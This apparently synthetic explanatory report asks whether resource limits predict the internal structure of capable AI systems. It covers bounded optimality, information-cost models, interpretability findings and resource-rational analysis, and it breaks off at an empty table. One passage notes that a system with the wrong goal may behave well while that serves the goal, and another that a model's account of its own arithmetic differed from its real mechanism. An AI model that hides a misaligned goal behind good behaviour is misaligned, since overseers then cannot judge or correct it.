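# Do resource limits predict the internal structure of capable AI systems?

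## What would it mean for resource limits to predict internal structure?

A resource limit is a bound on, or a penalty for using, something a system needs to compute, such as memory, time, data or energy. Every real learner works under several at once. A brain is limited by the size of the skull and the energy it gets from food, while an AI system is limited by the capacity of its chips, how long users will wait for an answer, and how much data it can learn from. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have long used such limits to explain behaviour, for instance why people often settle for an option that is good enough.

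A harder question is whether we can predict a system's internal structure from its task and available resources, before examining it. Internal structure means the parts, representations and algorithms that produce the system's behaviour. For capable AI systems, the main candidates are separate modules, an explicit goal pursued by search, and a collection of rules of thumb that take little computation. These lead to quite different expectations about how a system will fail and what, if anything, it will aim at.

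### Networks, training and circuits

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units, or neurons. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes on to the next layer. The weights are the network's main parameters, and a large model has billions of them. In a network for images, early layers may come to detect edges while deeper ones combine simple features into faces, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, though no engineer writes those detectors in.

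Training sets a network's weights by gradient descent. The weights start at random values. The training program runs the network on examples and measures the error as a single number, the loss L. It then computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight w and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Gradient descent only makes small changes to the current weights. It does not compare all the networks that could do the job and pick the best one.

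Most leading language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which need not be whole words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then updates each token's numbers using earlier text, so that "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball" came before. Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate copies of this mechanism with their own weights, followed by a block of ordinary units. The model finally outputs a probability for every possible next token, and its basic training task is to predict the next token well.

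Reinforcement learning trains a system using a score instead of the correct next token. The system produces a whole answer or a series of actions, a human rater or an automatic check scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply this method to language models after the text-prediction stage, and also routinely use it to train networks that play games.

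A circuit is a subset of a network's components that accounts for most of the network's performance on one task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the network on one input, replace the activations of the suspected components with those from a different input, and check whether the output changes to match the second input.

### Same outputs, different mechanism

Suppose two programs add whole numbers from 0 to 99. One looks up the answer in a table with 10,000 rows, one for each pair of numbers. The other adds the digits column by column and carries the one. Both give the same output for every input, so comparing outputs can't tell them apart, but they need very different resources. For ten-digit numbers, the table would need 10^20 rows, while the column method would need only eight more steps and the same short list of digit sums. At its simplest, predicting structure from resource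 limits means expecting the column method when memory is short and the table when there is only time for a single step.

Real networks can fall somewhere in between. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, another computes the last digit exactly, and the network combines the two. When asked to explain its answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one, so a system's own description can't replace examining its internals.

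A larger set of behavioural tests is not always a substitute for examining a network's internals either. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs match exactly at the moment of response. They proved that no number of input–output trials at that delay can distinguish the two. Recording one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

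The neuroscientist David Marr gave these distinctions their usual names in 1982. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that solve it, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, addition is a problem, the table and the column method are two algorithms for it, and either could be implemented in silicon or on paper.

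*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to AI, and one of its examples shows how much can be predicted from the problem alone. Language models are trained to predict text, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing.

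That prediction, however, is about behaviour. Predicting the algorithm from the problem requires something more, and the obvious candidate is the amount of computation the algorithm needs. Resource-rational analysis, a method from cognitive science, derives a hypothesis about a mental mechanism by finding the best trade-off between the quality of its results and the computation it uses. Ku and colleagues present the method as a way to connect Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. They also point out that the distinction between algorithm and implementation is less clear in neural networks. In practice, researchers infer the algorithm from measurements of units and weights.

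### What would count as a module, a goal or a heuristic

The word "module" has two meanings. A structural module is a part with dense connections inside it and sparse connections to the rest of the network. A functional module does one job largely by itself. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) shows that a network can have moderately high structural modularity and almost no division of labour, so inferring a part's function from its connections is risky. To establish that a part is a functional module, an experimenter has to disable it and see which abilities suffer.

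Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks drawn from language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, then overwrote those neurons' activations while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. The gap was smaller for social reasoning, where overwriting the neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on tasks from other domains. This is good evidence for functional modules, but it doesn't show whether the neurons in each group also connect mainly to one another.

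Goal-directed structure means an internal representation of an outcome that the system uses to select actions and that could change independently of its knowledge. The natural test is to edit only the goal and see whether the system competently pursues the new outcome. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes nearly this experiment, on a network that navigates mazes towards a piece of cheese. The researchers edited one channel of activations that seemed to track the cheese, to send the network to a square they chose. In 13 × 13 mazes, the probability of taking the path to that square averaged 0.647. Editing every channel they suspected of tracking the cheese raised it to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the edited channels were only part of what steers the network.

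Decoding gives weaker evidence than editing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a rough map of the goal's location and several upcoming moves from the activations of a language model crossing a grid. The model's actions broadly fitted what they decoded. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour, so it takes an intervention to show that the system uses it.

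A system can also have a goal or a plan without search, that is, without computing the consequences of several possible actions before choosing one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines a network trained on a box-pushing puzzle. Changing the network's internal record of future box movements changed the movements themselves, so the network was using that record as a plan. The researchers found no mechanism for weighing one plan against another, and they call their evidence for search very limited.

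A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation, uses little of the available information, and works in a limited range of cases. A system made of heuristics should contain many small parts that each respond to some narrow condition, with no common procedure behind them. Disabling one part should cause errors in the cases it covers and leave most others unaffected. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports something close to this in several language models. Individual neurons responded when, for example, one of the numbers in a sum fell within a certain range, and the unordered combination of such neurons explained most of the models' accuracy. The paper concludes that the models used neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

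One system can contain all of these. A Claude model that adds by combining rough and exact paths also picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the planned word "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead; when they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". This planning looks like a goal, at least over one line of verse, while the model's arithmetic looks more like heuristics. A module can also contain many heuristics, and a goal can operate by choosing among them. A useful prediction therefore has to specify which structure will handle which task.

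### The limits

Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, name space, time, energy and data as the limits that brains and AI systems share. For trained networks a finer division helps:

- Parameters: the number of weights, which caps how much a network can store. The cap is looser than it looks, because a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions (superposition).
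- Sequential depth: how many operations can happen one after another. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, though it can gain extra steps by writing out intermediate reasoning. Butkus and colleagues put the brain's allowance at about a hundred serial steps in a second-long thought.
- Total computation: all the arithmetic, in training or in producing an answer. A wide, shallow network can use a great deal of it with little depth.
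- Training data: how many examples there are and how much they vary.
- Connections: how many links run between parts, how long they are, and how much they can carry.
- Noise and energy: how reliable the signals are and what it costs to strengthen them. Brains feel this keenly, since they use roughly a fifth of the body's energy. In ordinary language-model training, as Han and colleagues note, nothing in the loss charges for active neurons, so an energy shortage cannot be what produced the modules they found.

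These limits trade off against one another. Butkus and colleagues trained over a thousand image-recognition networks with separate charges added to the loss:

L = L_task + λ_breadth · L_breadth + λ_depth · L_depth + λ_time · L_time

Each λ sets how heavily training penalizes the use of one resource. Raising λ_depth, for example, pushes the network toward fewer layers. Shallow, wide networks reached accuracy comparable to that of deep, narrow ones, and extra passes through the same layers could make up for a lack of either depth or width. Knowing only that a system's resources are limited therefore lets us predict almost nothing about its form. We also need to know which resource is scarce relative to the others.

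### Four steps from a limit to a structure

Any argument that runs from a limit to an internal structure needs four claims, and it fails if one of them does.

1. The limit determines which programs are best. The standard here is bounded optimality, the property of a program that performs at least as well as any other the same machine could run in the same environment. A machine with room for 1,000 rows cannot hold the full table for two-digit sums, but it can carry the one.
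2. The best programs share a structure. If several unlike programs tie for first place, knowing the limit does not reveal which of them will appear.
3. Training gets close to the best programs.
4. The result still holds in larger and more capable systems.

The claim about shared structure has received the most mathematical attention. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) named the kind of result that identifies which internal structures a selection process, such as evolution or training, will favour in a class of environments. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves one such result, that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches similar conclusions from the weaker assumption that the agent falls only slightly short of the best possible score on average.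 But these theorems show only that an agent must have the structure its tasks test. An agent whose goals all lie one step ahead does not need an accurate world model. The theorems also assume competence rather than limited resources, so they address only part of the question.

There is also some evidence of ties. He and colleagues studied ten training runs of one small language model that differed only in their random starting point. All ten reached 91 to 99% accuracy at choosing the name that completes a sentence. One attention head was enough to carry the answer in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads. How much this undermines a prediction depends on how detailed the prediction is, since three heads may share a procedure that one head could run alone.

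The effect of training makes it harder to predict internal structure from resource limits. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One evolved in an open-ended search with no fixed target, and its parts controlled different aspects of the picture almost entirely separately. The other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished image, and its control of the same aspects was scattered and tangled. The outputs were the same, so the difference in structure came from how each network reached its weights. These networks each draw only one picture, so they are very different from language models, and the extension to large models is a hypothesis.

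When Han and colleagues ran their analysis on GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, they found only a broad split between language and everything else. The finer separation among kinds of reasoning appeared in the large models, which, unlike GPT-2, could do the tasks. Someone who studied only GPT-2 would have predicted too little structure in larger models. Studying a small network could also lead to predicting too much structure, because a limit that shapes it may stop mattering as the network grows.

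### Inspection and forecasting

A working theory of this kind would save effort for people who inspect AI systems. In an audit of seven language models, He and colleagues used about 8 million interventions on stored activations to find and assess candidate circuits, and about 340,000 live interventions to confirm them. A theory that narrowed the candidates in advance would reduce the number of interventions needed for the first step.

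Forecasts of what AI systems will aim at depend on structure even more directly, because behaviour is a poor guide to goals. Arghal and colleagues give two reasons: a system may fail at something because it lacks the ability and not the goal, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well whenever good behaviour serves that goal. One common argument that advanced AI will be goal-directed is that an explicit goal is an efficient way to be capable across many situations. This argument is about the best programs, so it applies to real systems only if training finds those programs and larger systems keep the same form. If systems turn out to rely mostly on heuristics instead, the more likely failure is that they perform well on familiar cases but go wrong on strange ones, in no particular direction.

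## What is the best program for a limited machine?

To predict a system's structure from its resource limits, we first need a standard for which programs are best. Economists mostly used expected utility, under which an agent should score each possible outcome, weight the scores by their probabilities, and take the action with the highest total. Early AI researchers mostly used a logical standard, under which an agent should take actions that it believes are guaranteed to achieve its goals. Both standards ignore the computation needed to find the right action. In chess, for example, the rules determine a best move in every position, but no computer could find it by working through every line of play.

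### From "good enough" to bounded-optimal

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, objected to the economists' standard. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing power organisms actually have. Simon introduced the phrase "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. The agents in his models "satisfice", meaning they consider options until one meets a preset aspiration level, then stop. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), point out that this work sometimes calculated the best aspiration level but never varied the agent's design, so it couldn't show which design was best.

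In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished "type I" rationality, which ignores the time and effort of thinking, from "type II", which takes them into account. Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987, put online in 2013) contains an early use of the term "bounded optimality". In one of its examples, a computer in an intensive-care unit must estimate the probability that a patient with breathing trouble has a certain condition. The computer can run random simulations, which become precise slowly, or analyse a simplified model, which improves quickly and then levels off. The simulations are the better choice if the patient can wait. If the patient's oxygen drops, delay does more harm and the simplified model becomes the better choice. Under severe time pressure, a stored rule may work better than any calculation. Horvitz sketched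 the curves for these methods rather than measuring them, but they show how the best method can change when only the harm from delay changes.

For Horvitz, bounded optimality meant picking the most valuable strategy from a set the system already has. Russell and Subramanian extended the choice to every program the machine can run, and distinguished four kinds of rationality:

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Thinking takes it no time.
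- A calculatively rational agent eventually works out what the best action was when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line to the end qualifies, though it may take 10^50 times too long.
- A metalevel-rational agent chooses the best series of computations for each decision, counting what they cost. But making that choice also takes computation, often more than the original problem.
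- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that performs best on its machine.

### Choosing programs instead of actions

Formally, a machine M can run a finite set of programs, L_M. Running program l on M in environment E produces a history of events, and a utility function U gives that history a score, V(l, M, E). The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest score:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

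If the designer doesn't know which environment the machine will face, V is the average over the possible ones, weighted by their probabilities.

Perfect rationality takes its maximum over all ways of turning observations into actions, including many that no program on M could carry out in time. L_M contains only programs that M can run, so a best one always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs. Far fewer play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best average result under tournament conditions, though nobody knows which.

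The best program for a limited machine will sometimes play a bad move, because the thinking needed to avoid it would have hurt its play more elsewhere in the game. Asking what the machine should have done in that position makes little sense if it couldn't have worked out the answer in time. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, and that we can only ask which configuration does best on average.

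Choosing among programs also avoids an infinite regress. An agent that has to work out how much thought a decision deserves must also work out how much thought that question deserves, and so on. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, raise this objection to metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. Subtracting a penalty for thinking from utility only creates a new quantity to maximise, and maximising it takes further thinking. Under bounded optimality, a designer finds the best program in advance and the machine only runs it.

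Metareasoning also differs from bounded optimality in what it assumes about a program's structure. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) notes that metareasoning assumes a design with two levels, one that thinks about actions and one that directs the thinking. Bounded optimality does not assume this design, so a two-level program is preferred only if it scores higher than the alternatives.

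Limits on memory can change the best program as much as limits on time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When players without resource limits play a fixed number of rounds, the only stable outcome is defection. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Neyman that a mostly cooperative outcome is also stable if the players are simple machines with few enough memory states for the number of rounds.

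### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian had to work with a much smaller set of programs to prove anything about particular ones. They imagine a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends it to a bin before the next letter arrives. The machine has several recognition procedures, each with a known run time t and quality q, where q is the average reward for following its recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. At the deadline, the machine acts on the answer from the finished procedure with the highest q.

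The best list of procedures depends on how time is limited or penalized. If the deadline is known, the best list contains only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second instead lowers the value of the answer by a fixed amount c, the best list contains only the procedure with the highest q − ct, because running another first would use time without improving the final answer. If the deadline is uncertain, a sequence can do better, because a quick procedure supplies an answer in case the next letter arrives before a slower one finishes.

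Russell and Subramanian simulated this with 40 networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run, with the slower ones being more accurate. At the best operating speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware. This advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. They suggest that a bounded agent in a realistic environment should have "a variety of default behaviours of graded sophistication". This is a prediction about structure, and it comes more from uncertainty about time than from a shortage of it.

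### When different programs tie

The paper's worked example has a quick procedure (quality 0.2, 2 seconds), a medium one (0.5, 5 seconds) and a slow one (0.7, 7 seconds). The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

Medium on its own finishes before the deadline half the time, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If quick runs first, its answer is available from second 2 to second 7, and medium's answer from second 7 to second 10. That scores (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.25. Running all three in order also scores 0.25, because slow would finish at second 14, after the last possible deadline.

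The third program ties with the second because it only adds a procedure that never finishes. Medium alone also ties with quick followed by medium, even though only the latter has a fallback. Running quick first provides an early answer but delays medium by 2 seconds. By Russell and Subramanian's formula for uniform deadlines, the net change is (0.2 × 5 − 0.5 × 2) / 10 = 0. With two procedures, running one before the other helps only if the first has higher quality per second, and here all three procedures have 0.1.

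If quick takes 1.5 seconds, running it before medium scores (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.275, which breaks the tie in favour of the fallback. If quick takes 2.5 seconds, the pair scores 0.225 and medium should run alone. These scores and the table below are this report's own calculations using the paper's formula, except for the score for all three procedures at the original speed, which comes from the paper.

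| Program | Original times | Quick takes 1.5 s | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, medium | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.375 |
| Quick, slow | 0.21 | 0.245 | 0.455 |
| Medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.435 |

Doubling the machine's speed changes the best programs completely. The procedure *slow* contributes nothing to any of the best programs on the original machine, but every best program on the faster machine depends on it. Running all three procedures is no longer among the best choices on the faster machine.

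### What the asymptotic version gives up

If half a second can change the best program, exact bounded optimality is a poor basis for general results. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare algorithms, and usually solve it by ignoring constant factors in run time. Russell and Subramanian do the same in defining asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there is some constant k for which

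V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

for every rival program l′ and every environment complexity n above some threshold. V* is the worst score at that complexity, and kM is the same machine with k times the speed or memory. In other words, a faster or larger machine is all that l needs to match any rival.

This slack makes it possible to build a universal program, which runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. In the example, on a machine four times as fast, the universal program always has an answer at least as good as that of a program designed for the particular pattern of deadlines. It only needs a signal to stop.

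But the slack also makes it harder to infer a program's structure. For the three procedures above, the universal list is "do nothing, quick, quick, slow". It leaves out medium, the only procedure that appears in every best program for the original machine. So we can't tell which of these procedures a program contains just from knowing that it is asymptotically bounded-optimal. The constant also matters in practice, since few AI developers would accept a fourfold increase in computing costs.

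Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically optimal designs should remain stable across a fairly wide range of machine speeds and environments. They exclude machines so small that a slight change alters the best design, and machines powerful enough to compute perfectly rational decisions. If they are right, a design that is good today should still be good on next year's hardware. This would help a forecaster who already knew the design, but other designs could be just as good.

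### Maximising utility without representing it

A bounded-optimal program does not have to contain U, the utility function it maximises. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, U defines the designer's problem and lies outside the agent. They write that some agents may represent it explicitly, but "this is by no means required".

In its mail-sorter example, "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" proves that there is always an optimal list that runs from the lowest-quality procedure to the highest, so the machine can act on its latest answer. It doesn't need to store the value of a correct delivery or the penalty for a rejected letter, because the designer already used those numbers to choose the list. If the penalty increased, the machine would keep using the old list until someone worked out a new one. In a system with goal-directed structure, changing the stored goal would redirect the system.

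The model treats each procedure as a black box, so performing as well as the hardware allows doesn't imply that a system represents what it is trying to achieve. A procedure could still work by searching for a way to reach an explicit goal, but anyone who expects limited machines to have explicit goals has to show that programs with them score higher in the environments that matter.

### A price on information

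Bounded optimality requires a full description of the machine. A second approach replaces that description with a single price on information. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, took the mathematics from statistical physics. The agent starts with default probabilities Q(x) of choosing each option x, and deliberation changes them to P(x). The best P maximises

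F[P] = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent's choices from the default, and 1/α sets the penalty for moving them. In the solution, P(x) is proportional to Q(x) · e^(αU(x)). For two options with utilities 1 and 0 that are equally likely by default, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time when α = 1 and 99% of the time when α = 5. The agent doesn't deliberate when α = 0 and approaches perfect rationality as α grows without limit.

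Ortega and colleagues derive the logarithm from a model of search in which an agent draws options at random until it finds an acceptable one. If one option in 1,000 is acceptable, the agent needs about 1,000 draws on average. The derivation requires search effort to add up when a search is split into stages, and only a logarithm has that property. This search therefore takes about 10 bits of effort, and a one-in-a-million search takes about 20. The agent never has to calculate F. It can draw options from Q, accept each with a probability that rises with its utility, and stop at the first acceptance, which is a randomised form of Simon's satisficing.

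The approach makes definite predictions about abstraction. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) penalizes an agent for mutual information, which here measures how closely its actions depend on the situation. In one example, a shop's system uses what a customer has bought to recommend another item. The ideal companion item is worth 3 units of utility, the best-seller in the same category 2.2, and the best-seller in a broader group of categories 1.6. When the penalty per unit of information is low, the best system has a separate recommendation for each purchase. As the penalty rises, it gives the same recommendation for all purchases in a category, then for all purchases in a broader group. The set of recommendations changes in sharp steps and stays the same between them.

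A limit on one part can also change what another part should represent. In a second example, an animal senses the size of other animals and decides whether to hunt or flee. When the penalty on the computation used to choose actions is low, the best sensor tells small prey apart, because different hunting methods suit them, but groups all large predators together, because the right response to any of them is to flee. Genewein and colleagues then made this penalty ten times larger and left the penalty on sensing unchanged. The best sensor stopped distinguishing small prey from medium-sized prey, because the benefit of treating them differently no longer outweighed the penalty.

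Hierarchy needs more special conditions. Splitting work between two stages helps only if the first stage uses fewer resources per bit and lacks the capacity to do the whole job. Their medical example has six types of disease, an automatic test that makes a first diagnosis, and specialists who can investigate further. When the test had three possible results, the specialists could improve on its diagnosis. With six, the best design gave all the work to the test and left the specialists idle. So high resource use per bit doesn't produce a hierarchy by itself.

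These predictions concern which situations a system treats as the same and are much less informative about how it computes. The information cost of a one-stage system depends only on which action follows which situation. A table of sums and the column method of addition give identical answers, so they have identical information costs, even though the table needs far more memory. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a lower bound for any implementation and can't be used directly to analyse a specific one. They also chose the stages in their multi-stage examples in advance.

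The information cost also doesn't correspond neatly to time. The one-in-a-million search takes twice as many bits as the one-in-a-thousand search, but a machine that checks options one at a time would need a thousand times as long. Ortega and colleagues say the exact relationship between information costs and ordinary measures of time and memory is unknown. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* derives a wider class of cost functions that includes the logarithmic one. Most of them need not add up across stages, so a prediction may depend on which one the theorist picks.

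Some AI training uses this kind of trade-off. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) includes entropy regularisation among its special cases. This is a term in some reinforcement learning that rewards a system for keeping its choices varied. But the term applies to the choice of actions and doesn't penalise the computation used to choose them.

### From "optimal" to "has this structure"

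Even if someone proves that the best program for a machine has a certain structure, a real system under the same limits might not have it, for several reasons.

The result may depend on details of the machine that a list of limits leaves out. The mail sorter runs one procedure at a time. If it could run quick, medium and slow side by side at full speed, they would score 0.37 together, by the same arithmetic as before, and their order would no longer matter. The result also depends on which programs are in L_M. Russell and Subramanian prove that certain lists of procedures beat other lists, but they don't compare those lists with a network that gradually refines a single answer.

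A deeper problem is that programs with different internal structures can tie. V depends only on what a program does and when, so two programs that produce the same actions at the same times on M have the same score, however different they are inside. A limit can separate two programs only if it makes one too slow or too big to behave as well as the other. On a machine with room for an addition table and time for the column method, both are optimal. Russell speaks of "one or some small equivalent class" of optimal programs, but the class is small only if we ignore internal differences. If the best chess program left one of its 8 megabytes unused, filling that space with different data would give more than 2^8,000,000 equally good programs.

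Most of those differences are arguably trivial, and exact ties between interestingly different programs should be rare. Medium and quick-then-medium tied only because they had equal quality per second, and any change to quick's run time would have broken the tie. Real systems also face several limits at once, so one design will usually have an advantage. But to predict which one, we'd have to know the run times to within a fraction of a second. Predictions should be more reliable where a limit is severe enough to make the alternatives fail outright, as a memory limit does to the addition table for ten-digit numbers.

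Calling a system optimal after the fact is also risky because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, someone can construct an objective that any given policy maximises. "Optimal under its limits" is informative only if the limits and the objective come from somewhere other than the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The same requirement applies to resource-rational analysis of human thinking.

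The best program can also be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian give efficient methods for finding the best list for some kinds of deadline. For arbitrary deadlines, they report John Binder's result that an algorithm needs exponentially many lookups in the worst case if it can only look up the deadline probabilities one at a time. Even this problem, which only involves arranging ready-made procedures, is far easier than finding a whole program. Genewein and colleagues had trouble even with small examples. Their method for multi-stage systems has no proof of convergence, and its answer sometimes depended on where it started.

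A learner can still get close to the best score. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned procedure is within ε of the best procedure with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within ε_q of the true value, then with high probability the resulting program scores within ε + 2ε_q of the optimum. However, a nearly optimal score doesn't imply a nearly optimal structure. At the original run times, six of the seven programs in the table are within 0.05 of the best score, including slow alone, which has no part in common with medium alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks settle on similar structures.

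The theory does support a more modest prediction about what all the best programs share. On the original machine, the four best lists differ in length and in whether they have a fallback, but all of them contain medium. On the machine that is twice as fast, all the best lists contain slow. In this example, the limits determine which procedure the best programs rely on most, but not how the rest of the program is arranged.

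## How well do resource limits explain the structure of human thinking?

Russell and Subramanian could work out the mail sorter's best program because they knew every procedure it could run and how long each one took. Psychologists have no such specification for the brain. They mostly see what people choose and how quickly, and infinitely many mechanisms could produce the same choices. Psychologists have still put a lot of work into deriving mental mechanisms from resource limits, and we can judge from their results how far the approach can go.

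### Deriving a mental mechanism

Resource-rational analysis narrows down the candidates by assuming that the mind makes good use of limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, set out five steps:

1. Describe what a mental ability is for, as a problem with an ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that the mind might use to approximate the solution. Specify what their resources cost and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
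3. Find the algorithm in that class with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with data from people.
5. If they disagree, revise the problem or the assumed limits and start again. Stop when the assumptions are realistic enough.

The method extends rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed in 1990. Rational analysis predicts behaviour from people's goals and environment, and assumes as little as possible about their mental limits. Step 2 adds the operations a mind can perform and the resources each one uses, so the method can also predict a mechanism.

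The third step applies bounded optimality to a single decision. The best heuristic is

h_best = argmax ( E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] ), over all h in H_B

H_B is the set of heuristics brain B can carry out, and u(result) is the value of the decision a heuristic produces. E[...] is the average over possible outcomes. The cost depends on how long the heuristic runs (t_h), which mental resources it uses (ρ), and what those resources would be worth elsewhere (λ). For example, spending an hour comparing toasters has a high cost if the person has something better to do with that hour.

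Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved this equation already, so a person only needs to follow the resulting rule, without solving the equation themselves. Because experience is also limited, their second version of the equation averages over the environments a person might plausibly be in. They don't expect people to match either version perfectly.

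In a simple guessing game, one of two buttons pays out on each round, the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30%. The best policy is always to press left, but people tend to press it only about 70% of the time. They would do this if they imagined one outcome on each round and acted on it. Vul and colleagues calculated in 2014 that imagining just one outcome earns the most reward per unit of time when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining an outcome.

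In the button game, a single simulation picks the winning button 58% of the time, and a majority vote among seven picks it 65% of the time, which increases winnings per round by 12%. If pressing a button takes three times as long as one simulation, the six extra simulations make each round two and a half times as long, so they aren't worth running. If pressing takes 100 times as long, they lengthen the round by only 6%, so they are worth running. Higher stakes also justify more simulations. This broadly fits experiments in which people moved towards always choosing the better option as the money at stake increased.

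That analysis explains a habit psychologists already knew about. Predicting a mechanism that nobody has proposed before would be a better test of the method, and Lieder and Griffiths report one such case from 2017. People chose between bets whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Each payoff stayed hidden until the person clicked on it. Lieder and colleagues had a computer search for the best strategy, with a penalty for gathering information. For problems with low stakes and one colour much likelier than the rest, the search found a new strategy, which is to reveal the payoffs for the likeliest colour only, one bet at a time, and take the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy on the kinds of problem for which it was optimal.

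This is good evidence because the prediction came before the data and the clicks recorded people's steps as well as their final choices. The clicks don't show what people did with each number after seeing it, so part of the mechanism is still a guess.

Work on planning gave a more mixed result. In studies from 2017 and 2018, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent. The analysis also correctly predicted that people would plan differently in different environments and would settle for less as they gathered more information. But their planning steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time, so it was an unreliable step-by-step description of how they planned. Most of the programs for the mail sorter likewise scored close to the best one without resembling it.

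### Why have two systems?

Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Most formal models assume this division. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), for example, derives a formula for people's choices from constrained optimisation, with one term for how often System 2 overrides System 1. But the derivation starts with two systems, so it can't explain why there are two.

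Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, ask why a mind should have two systems "rather than, say, one or 93". They answer that a mind with more systems can match its effort more closely to each problem, but also has to spend time and effort choosing between them. In an earlier paper, *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), they calculated the best number of systems for making a single choice between two options and for planning a series of actions with uncertain results. In both cases, the best number depended on how much the problems varied and how much time and effort it took to choose a system.

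An invented example shows why. Suppose a person faces equal numbers of decisions worth 1, 4 and 20 points. A snap answer is right 65% of the time and takes no points off the score. Brief thought is right 80% of the time and takes off 0.5 points, and long thought is right 95% of the time and takes off 1.5 points. The table gives the average points left after these deductions.

| Method | 1-point decision | 4-point decision | 20-point decision | Average |
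|---|---|---|---|---|
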